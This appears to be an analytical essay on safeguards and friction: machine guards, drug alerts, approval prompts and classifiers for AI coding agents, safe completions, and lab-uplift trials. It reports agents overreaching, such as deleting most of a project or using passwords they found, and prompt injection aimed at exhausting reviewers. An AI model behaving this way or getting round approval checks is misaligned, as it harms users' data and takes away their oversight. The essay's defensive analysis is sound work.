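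Better screening might help more. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of clinics affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, the software left out many clinically unimportant warnings. Doctors accepted 40 percent of the 24,849 remaining alerts, compared with 8 percent in the Saudi hospital. The clinics differed from the hospital in many other ways, so screening may not explain the whole gap. Even with screening, when reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 doctors who overrode alerts most often, they judged almost a third inappropriate.

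### Guards that get in the way

Many industrial machines have a guard, such as a door that cuts power to a saw when opened. Workers often disable these guards. For *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006) collected 940 questionnaires from safety experts in Germany, mainly about metalworking companies. The experts estimated that workers had permanently defeated 14 percent of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23 percent.

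Germany's statutory accident insurers repeated the study between 2020 and 2022 with 839 people, most of them safety professionals. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published by the insurers' umbrella organisation, DGUV, puts the share of machines with defeated safeguards at 27 percent, including 10 percent where the defeat is permanent. The earlier figure was 37 percent, but the new survey covered many more industries. In wood and metal companies, which the first study covered, the share was 40 percent, so there may have been no improvement there. Across the whole survey, 57 percent of respondents believed that the practice had become less common over the past decade.

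Both figures are estimates, and the people who answered a survey advertised at safety fairs and on social media may not be typical. Workers also have reason to hide a disabled guard from the safety officer. Even so, a quarter of respondents in the newer survey knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard at their company or one they supervised. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) puts the national total at about 10,000 injuries a year.

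Workers defeat guards mainly because the guards obstruct legitimate work. In the newer survey, 63 percent of respondents named troubleshooting as a task for which workers most often do this, and just over half named setup and repair. A mechanic trying to find out why a machine jams has to watch it move, but the guard stops it as soon as the door opens. Lüken and colleagues examined 202 cases in detail and found that workers could not use some machines in certain modes without defeating the guard. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) gives the same explanation, that manufacturers often provide no safe way to set up or troubleshoot the machine. In a statement on the 2006 study, DGUV reports that the great majority of the affected machines were recent models, so old equipment does not explain the problem. DGUV also reports that some suppliers gave customers instructions and tools for disabling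 the guards.

How often workers defeat a guard also depends on its type. About 45 percent of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards such as doors. Only 15 percent said this of devices such as light barriers and two-hand controls, which workers generally find less of a hindrance.

Defeating a guard comes with the bulk discount that Dwork and Naor wanted to keep out of their email puzzles, because a worker pays once and then saves time at every later interruption. Let n be the number of times the guard will interrupt legitimate work, t the time lost to each interruption, and b the cost of disabling the guard, including the risk of punishment. Disabling it pays if

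n × t > b

Suppose the burden of disabling a guard, b, is equivalent to 10 minutes of work, and each interruption takes 2 minutes. Disabling the guard then saves a mechanic time overall after five interruptions, which takes about two hours if the guard interrupts 20 times in an eight-hour shift, but five months if it interrupts once a month.

A company can raise b with tamper-resistant switches and discipline, or lower n with a better design, such as a machine with a setup mode that lets the blade turn very slowly while the door is open. Lowering n also saves honest workers time. Managers can also lower b without meaning to. Half of the respondents knew of a case where a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard. Where superiors tolerated the practice, workers had defeated safeguards on 33 percent of machines, compared with 23 percent elsewhere.

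Drug alerts fit the inequality well because they interrupt legitimate work almost every time they appear, and dismissing one takes a click. Ignition interlocks fit it less well. Most offenders avoid installing one because of the cost and stigma, even though the device seldom stops a sober driver. Once it is installed, sober drivers rarely have a reason to tamper with it, and regular inspections make tampering risky.

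Checks should therefore seldom interrupt legitimate work, so that people doing that work leave them in place for everyone else. A permanently disabled guard is especially dangerous to a colleague who doesn't know that it no longer works. Fewer interruptions won't make a check acceptable to someone who wants the dangerous result.

### Interlocks for AI agents

An approval prompt for an AI agent is a soft stop, so it fails if a tired engineer clicks "yes" out of habit. An interlock would instead make it impossible to delete the production database until the company has a working backup. It could operate in four steps:

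1. The agent requests the deletion. Its own account has no permission to delete the database.
2. A separate program restores the latest backup to a spare machine and compares it with the live data.
3. If the copy is recent and complete, the program issues a permission for that database alone, which works once and expires after 10 minutes.
4. If the copy fails the test, the database stays where it is and the engineer sees what went wrong.

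The test has to run outside the agent, because an agent that checks its own work could report a backup that it only assumed existed. The database also has to reject any deletion that lacks the permission, because a rule written only in the agent's instructions wouldn't stop other scripts with database access.

This interlock can't detect whether the engineer has picked the wrong database. A mistaken deletion still goes ahead, but the company can restore the data from the backup. The backup also protects against sabotage, as long as the saboteur can't delete it.

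Restoring a large database might take hours, and engineers would soon look for a way around such a slow check. The company could run the test every night, so that engineers normally get permission within seconds, and exempt disposable test databases, which they delete much more often. The interlock could also block necessary actions, the problem that ended the Philadelphia trial. If a customer has a legal right to have their data erased, for example, requiring a complete backup first would stop the company from complying. Two senior engineers could jointly override the interlock in such cases and record their reasons.

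For payments, a two-person rule may be more suitable. An agent could prepare a transfer, but the bank would release anything over £10,000 only after two employees had each signed with their own key. The agent would have neither key. Suppose each employee overlooks one false invoice in ten. If they check independently, both will miss only one in a hundred. If both only read the agent's summary, they are likely to make the same mistake, so the second signature adds little. The second employee should therefore confirm the supplier's bank details from another source. A high threshold also helps, because an employee has time to telephone the supplier when checking two payments a day, but not when checking 200.

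Because these designs are borrowed from cars, hospitals and factories, an AI company would have to measure how often they blocked its own users without good reason. They work only where a machine can test for the danger. A program can check a backup or count signatures, but no instrument can show whether someone who asks an AI model how to break into a computer network has been hired to protect the network or plans to steal from it.

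## Approval prompts for AI agents

When no program can test whether an action is dangerous, developers usually have the agent show a person an approval prompt. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 used such prompts in April 2026. Each prompt takes only a click and a few seconds, but a single programming task can trigger dozens, so users may come to dismiss them as routinely as doctors dismiss drug alerts.

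### What triggers a prompt

A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program called a harness. The model proposes a step, such as reading a file or running a command. The harness checks the step against its rules, then runs it, blocks it or asks the user to approve it.

Coding agents have different rules for when to ask for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked before their built-in tools changed a file in the user's project, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor did not. Commands are harder to sort, because one line of text can start any program on the computer. Five of the six agents each came with 10 to about 150 rules that match a command's text against patterns, but a rule against the usual delete command doesn't stop a Python script that deletes the same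 file.

An approval prompt typically shows the user a command and lets them run it, run it and stop being asked about similar ones, or refuse. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. The prompt showed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. One option was to stop being asked about the editing command in the middle of the script. That command can rewrite any text file the user owns.

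That option, often labelled "always allow", creates a rule that lets every later matching command run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had created such a rule for commands. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions that month started with the prompts switched off.

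In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely inspect or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode did not let users approve anything in advance.

### Whose mistakes a prompt can catch

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

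1. It is overeager. It understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find.
2. It makes an honest mistake, such as taking a shared database for a test copy.
3. Someone has planted instructions in a file or web page that hijack the agent, an attack known as prompt injection.
4. It pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not currently see in practice.

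An approval prompt goes to the person who gave the agent its task, so a malicious user who wants the company's database deleted will simply click "yes". Approval prompts add more friction to dangerous actions than to safe ones, but they don't add any more for malicious users than for other users. An AI company therefore shouldn't count them as protection against misuse by its own customers.

Approval prompts can stop an outsider who hijacks the agent, but that attacker can also target the reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

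### How carefully people answer

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, the decline in attention as people answer many prompts. But a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because if 97 requests in 100 are safe, a perfectly careful user will approve 97. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. This isn't conclusive either, since people can reject a plan because they want a different design.

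A better test must include a request that people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, and the research company recorded the answer.

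The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6 percent. An automated classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused. Both stopped 137, and neither stopped the remaining 110. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

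The gap is too large to dismiss, though the test has weaknesses. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have cared less than developers do at work. Some of the decline over a session may come from fast clickers, who are more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers and the classifier refused in this test, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if people interrupt it less.

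For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee found careful reading exhausting, and another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

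About three-quarters of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That could make real reviewers better than Anthropic's testers, but respondents were describing their own habits, and nobody tested them with a planted command.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily check its actions as carefully, and reviewing the code won't reveal that the agent read a password file along the way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't, so warning people about the risks may not be enough.

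How often people click is also a poor measure of oversight. Participants in the interview study *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described approving actions and sending further instructions without thinking about the content, because they were waiting to see whether the final result worked.

### Why Anthropic made automated review the default

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans used "auto mode" unless the user had chosen otherwise. On 22 October, the company announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the project freely, but a classifier must approve most other actions. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

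The classifier works in two stages. In the version Anthropic described in March, a quick first pass blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions. A slower second pass rechecked only the actions the first had flagged and reduced false alarms to 0.4 percent. Auto mode also ignores "always allow" rules broad enough to let any command through.

Anthropic argues for the classifier by comparing it with users who click through prompts or switch them off, and it is clearly an improvement on that behavior. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to favor the classifier. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a promotional article by Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

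The case for the classifier is much weaker when the alternative is a careful human reviewer. When Anthropic tested the March version on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, the classifier missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite their history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

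Evidence from real use is harder to interpret because users choose their own approval mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But people who follow Anthropic's advice use manual approval for their riskiest work, which could explain some of the difference.

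Some decisions still go to a human. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual prompts. Auto mode never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so users must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Customers in Vorwerck's article set similar limits. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks every call by hand when working on live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people.

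### Prompts that hide the consequence

A reviewer can read a whole prompt and still miss the danger. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't convey what the command would do, with some reports in both groups.

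The second problem can arise with very short commands. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. One developer turned off delete protection in Cursor to let the agent remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. Of the damage reports that mentioned whether the user recovered the data, 40 percent described some permanent loss.

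These numbers don't measure how often human review fails, because people rarely publish a report about a prompt that worked, and most of the 290 reports came from a site where programmers report software faults. The reports do show two problems that need different fixes. Some people have switched prompts off, so clearer wording can't help them. Others can't tell what a command does, and showing them fewer prompts won't change that.

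Automated reviewers can also miss danger that isn't visible in a command's text. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested them on pairs of tasks, one harmful and one safe, that differed only in code the reviewer didn't see. Claude Code's built-in classifier allowed harm in 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks. With a reviewer that received a report of each command's observed effects, the figure fell to 6.9 percent. The 89 percent in Anthropic's test therefore applies to commands whose danger is visible in the text.

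The same approach seems to help people. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent has copied the raw invoices into a report and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only someone who knows where the contents came from can see the problem.

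Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, linked in a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

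Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of going from the log to the consequence statement is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was an improvement of 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests in a study where half the requests were unsafe. They would probably miss more in ordinary work, where unsafe requests are rare.

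Better presentation can also mislead. The last of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the display had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

Another option is to let the agent act and ask afterwards. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. The system held the changes from the other 3 for the user to review. The user then makes one decision about visible results instead of dozens about obscure commands. Discarding changes can't undo a leak, so the system still asks before an agent opens sensitive files. It covers only files on the user's own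 computer, so it can't recall an email the agent has sent.

### Rules that users write in advance

If people answer prompts badly, they might do better by deciding calmly beforehand what to allow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

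One group decided whether to approve each action. A second group saw only the 10 actions that an AI reviewer had escalated, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions, 40 percent, compared with 60 percent in the group asked to approve every action and 54 percent in the group with the AI reviewer. This was mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then usually said yes. Users in this group had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead when asked about them.

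It is unclear why they approved more often than the others. Having written rules may have made them feel protected. Yan also assigned some late recruits directly to this group, so assignment was not fully random. An action counted as "overreach" if nobody had requested it, even if it did no harm. For example, some people may have wanted the $12 travel insurance.

The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but once Yan included setup time, the saving was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI reviewer reduced the number to 10, and people were no stricter with the prompts that remained. Sessions lasted about 11 minutes, probably too short for much fatigue to develop. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will examine each prompt closely just because there are fewer.

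### Typing against clicking

Perhaps the trouble is that a click takes no thought. The best direct test of this comes from hospitals, where a doctor with several records open can easily order a drug for the wrong patient. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups and followed them through 901,776 ordering sessions. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one group saw the patient's name, gender and age and clicked once to confirm; another had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open; and the third had no extra step.

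The click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16 percent, and re-entering the details reduced them by 40 percent. The uncertainty ranges, 2 to 28 percent and 29 to 50 percent, don't overlap. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reported a 35 percent fall in wrong-patient orders over eight weeks with a similar re-entry step.

Adelman and colleagues counted orders that a clinician cancelled and quickly placed again for a different patient. Telephone checks found that 76 percent of these were real mistakes. The measure leaves out errors that nobody noticed, the ones most likely to hurt a patient, so the trial showed that near misses fell but not whether harm did.

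Re-entry also adds work to many correct orders. According to Columbia University, about 58 orders in 100,000 went to the wrong patient. If re-entry prevents 40 percent of those errors, it prevents about 23 per 100,000 orders, or one in roughly every 4,300. A hospital might accept that, but a developer who had to type something 4,300 times to prevent one mistake would soon try to turn the requirement off.

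Re-entry took more effort than clicking, but it also made clinicians think about the right patient, and the trial can't separate the two effects. Other hospital research suggests that the information matters more than the effort. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that wrong-patient orders were less common when the screen showed the patient's photograph, which doesn't interrupt clinicians. Limiting clinicians to one open record at a time was very inconvenient but did not reduce errors, and some clinicians borrowed colleagues' logins to get around the limit.

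Typed confirmation of an AI agent's action should help most when the user has to recall something that would expose a mistake. If an engineer types the name of the database they mean to delete and the agent has selected a different one, the names won't match. If the prompt displays the name, the engineer can copy it without noticing the mistake. Neither version helps with a script that is dangerous because of code the engineer hasn't seen.

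The evidence for other kinds of effort is thinner. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, gave 24 people short writing tasks with six chatbots designed to be harder to use. One made users draft their own answer before it replied, and another showed its text only while they held down four keys at once. All six designs increased workload, time and people's sense that the writing was their own, but their effects on memory were inconsistent. Effort seemed useful when it went into the task, but seemed only to get in the way when it went into operating the interface. Chen and Gero did not measure harm or whether people caught the chatbot's errors.

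Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, came closer to testing detection. In their experiment with 398 people, one group had to state a position and a supporting argument for their essay before an AI would write text for them. Another group had to wait equally long, regardless of what they had written. Everyone then looked for errors in AI-written passages. The group that had to think first finished faster than the group that waited and classified the errors better, but the two groups were about equally accurate at finding them. The task was academic and did not involve destructive actions such as deletion.

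These two studies are the closest equivalents to making a user write a reason before approving a command, and neither shows that doing so would catch more of the dangerous ones. Doing the step by hand comes up in this research only as a preference, with one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees preferring to delete files personally rather than let an agent do it.

### A prompt budget

A company can decide how many prompts to allow by working backwards from the time that people will spend on them. Let T be the time a reviewer can give to prompts in a day, t the time needed to judge one, and s the time needed to get back to the interrupted work. The reviewer can then answer

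n = T / (t + s)

prompts with care. Suppose a developer will spend 10 minutes a day on approvals, and each interruption costs a further minute of lost concentration. Ten minutes and one minute are assumptions, but the reading times come from Hossain and colleagues:

| Prompt | Time to judge | Prompts in 10 minutes, reading time only | Prompts in 10 minutes, with a minute to resume work |
|---|---|---|---|
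| Short description | 16.3 seconds | 36 | 7 |
| Full log | 38.6 seconds | 15 | 6 |
| Consequence statement | 33.2 seconds | 18 | 6 |

When the interruption itself is counted, a good prompt burdens the user hardly more than a poor one. Replacing the short description with the consequence statement reduces the daily budget only from 7 prompts to 6, and in the experiment it reduced unsafe approvals from 55 to 24 percent.

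Six is very few compared with the dozens or hundreds of these decisions that Anthropic estimates developers face each day. Reading 200 prompts would take a developer nearly two hours, or more than five with the interruptions. Staying within the budget would require 194 of those 200 actions to go ahead or stop without a human decision.

The timing of approval prompts matters as well as their number. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmation at points during a long task with a single confirmation at the end. The 48 participants finished 13.5 percent faster with checks along the way, and 81 percent preferred them, presumably because they caught errors before the agent had built on them. The study did not measure damage.

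If one action in 2,000 is dangerous, a developer whose agent takes 200 actions a day will encounter one about every ten days. Over those ten days, a classifier with a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent would flag about 8 harmless actions and have an 89 percent chance of catching the dangerous one. Sending those flags to the developer would use less than one prompt a day, and about one flag in ten would mark a dangerous action. The other five prompts a day could go to actions that always deserve a look, such as changes to the production database, payments and messages to customers.

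But a flag that the developer can dismiss is weaker than a block. If developers wrongly approve 24 percent of the dangerous actions they see, the classifier and the developer together stop 68 percent (0.89 × 0.76), compared with 89 percent for the classifier alone. If developers catch 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, the combined figure falls to 12 percent. Auto mode avoids most of this loss because it normally sends a blocked action back to the agent, which has to find another route, and prompts the user only when the agent can't make progress.

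## Leaving the dangerous step to the human

Approval prompts don't stop malicious users, so an AI company may instead limit what the AI contributes. The AI helps with related work but leaves the harmful step to the user, or it explains the subject only in general terms. Anyone who wants the harmful result has to supply the remaining work and skill.

How much work that takes depends on which steps the company leaves to the user. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to get into an office server because nobody remembers the password. The server may belong to the user's employer or to someone else.

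| Response | What the AI does | What the human still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to help | Everything |
| General help | Explains how administrators normally recover access | Work out the details for this server and carry them out |
| Preparation | Writes the exact commands | Run them |
| Full execution | Gets into the server | Nothing |

General help and preparation are both partial, but they leave the human very different amounts of work. With the exact commands prepared, an intruder needs only a minute to run them, like the saboteur in the database example. General help leaves the difficult part undone, which can delay someone who lacks the skill to do it.

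### Safe completions

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published account of general help, and describes how the company trained GPT-5. OpenAI had taught earlier models to either comply or refuse depending on what the user seemed to intend, which works badly when the intention is unclear. In one example, an earlier model, o3, gave full calculations in answer to a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance. When the researchers reworded the question to sound more suspicious, o3 refused, although they were asking for the same information.

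GPT-5 learned to choose among three responses. It answers harmless requests in full. If a request is sensitive but not forbidden, it gives general guidance without operational detail, which OpenAI calls a safe completion. If it can't safely help even in part, it declines, explains why and suggests an alternative. For the fireworks question, GPT-5 withheld the calculations but referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data. A professional can get the figures there, so legitimate users lose little in this case.

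OpenAI's policy prohibits answers that provide "meaningful facilitation", meaning they would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. For example, GPT-5 may describe car thieves' usual methods in broad terms but may not guide someone through a theft. If the user states a harmful purpose, it should withhold even the general description.

During training, OpenAI scored each answer from 0 to 1 for safety (s) and for helpfulness (h), and rewarded the model with the product:

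reward = h × s

Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer that scores 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness gets 0.6, so the model learns to give as much help as the policy allows. A minor slip also lowers the reward less than a severe one, because the safety score s can take values between 0 and 1.

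Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users and had another AI model grade the answers. They first compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Safe completions made answers to ambiguous requests safer, and left safety about the same for requests that were clearly harmless or malicious. They then compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3 and found that it gave safe answers more often, by 9 percentage points for ambiguous requests and 10 points for malicious ones. The first comparison is better evidence for the method, since GPT-5 Thinking is newer than o3 and may be safer for other reasons.

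People who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared answers to 2,000 requests, all on the subject of illegal or harmful behaviour:

| Models compared | Measure | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | Answers judged safe | 87% | 90% |
| Matched pair | Answer judged the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Answers judged safe | 85% | 90% |
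| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Answer judged the more helpful of the two | 32% | 56% |

The unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 requests related to biological risks, the grader rated 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 percent for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, so its overall rate of moderately or highly harmful answers was at most about a third of o3's. In the matched pair, safety on these requests was equal and helpfulness rose by about half a point on a four-point scale.

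In the matched pair, helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than a point, but much of the increase probably came from more informative refusals. On this scale, a bare refusal scores 1 and safety advice scores 2, and the researchers counted only safe answers.

OpenAI was testing its own product, and it measured the answers rather than any harm they caused. Nobody in the study tried to complete a dangerous project by asking fifty questions and filling the gaps from other sources. General answers could help someone do this by teaching them which terms to search for. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach by keeping a model's existing refusals and adding explanations and safe alternatives.

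Anthropic has used a different kind of partial help. When a user asks Claude Fable 5 certain questions about biology, the system switches to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer, but a weaker one. At first this also affected people who asked about symptoms or their own test results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced these switches by about 85 percent in the company's tests.

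### When the manual step is a bottleneck

Leaving a step to the human prevents little misuse unless that step is a large part of the work. Let T be the time a task takes without AI, m the time the manual step takes, and k the factor by which AI speeds up everything else:

total time = (T − m) / k + m

For a 100-hour task in which AI makes the rest of the work 20 times faster:

| Manual step | Rest of the work | Total | Speed-up |
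|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 hours | 5 hours | 20 times |
| 5 hours | 4.75 hours | 9.75 hours | 10 times |
| 60 hours | 2 hours | 62 hours | 1.6 times |

If the manual step is only typing a command, the person keeps almost all of the speed-up. With a 5-hour step, they still finish in a day or two of work what used to take more than two weeks. The 60-hour step preserves most of the original friction, even if the AI does everything else instantly, but someone willing to spend 80 hours, who would previously have given up, can now finish.

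The same reasoning applies to the chance of success. If every stage must succeed, the chance of completing the task is the product of the chances at each stage:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

P, the chance of completing the whole task, can never be higher than the chance of completing the manual stage. Suppose a beginner has a 50 percent chance of completing each of four planning stages and a 10 percent chance of completing the manual one. P is then 0.6 percent. If AI raises the chance for each planning stage to 95 percent, P rises to 8 percent. That is still below 10 percent, but the beginner is now 13 times as likely to succeed.

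A company that looked only at the 10 percent ceiling would miss this increase. The manual step keeps the increase small only if that step was already the main obstacle. If the beginner had started with a 90 percent chance at each planning stage, the same AI would have raised the total chance from 6.6 to just 8.1 percent.

Both calculations assume that the AI can't help with the manual step. If coaching raised the beginner's chance at that step from 10 to 20 percent, the chance of completing the task would double as well. The ceiling also applies only to a single attempt. Someone with an 8 percent chance per attempt has a 57 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

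### Novices in the laboratory

Biology is the main test of whether hands-on work can be such a bottleneck. Producing a biological weapon requires laboratory skill, which people usually learn through practice and supervision. AI models already do well on written questions. In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Researchers then ran trials to test whether beginners could turn that knowledge into results. They call the difference that AI makes "uplift".

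The first was a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and asked them to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three people in the AI group and one in the internet-only group finished. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. The groups were far too small to show whether AI caused the difference, and staff helped anyone who got stuck.

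*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial with 153 people, most of them undergraduates. The participants spent eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Nobody received written methods or technical training. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the trial tested the effect of unrestricted coaching.

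| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Kept cells growing in a dish | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Kept cells growing, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The two groups differed by one person on the main outcome. With so few successes, the data are consistent with AI users being anywhere from a quarter as likely to succeed to 2.6 times as likely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 percent. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

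AI may therefore have helped, and other results suggest that it did. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The result surprised people who study the subject. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would complete the core tasks. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

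But the trial supports the bottleneck argument less clearly than the main result suggests. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends heavily on manual skill and a trained eye, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, where they needed the right sequences and materials and the models often suggested the wrong ones. Some of the failures therefore came from errors in the AI's advice, which better models could remove even if users' manual skills stayed the same.

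The models date from mid-2025, and current ones are far more capable. About 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to them, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR, warns that such trials may underestimate what AI can do for people who have had more time to learn to use it. However, Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. A real attacker would have to find both and then join the separate tasks into one project.

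Anthropic also reported a small laboratory study in September 2025, which AI for Less Suffering quotes. The study found no uplift, but all participants "did surprisingly well", including those with only the internet. If beginners can already do the hands-on work, leaving it to them is a weak safeguard.

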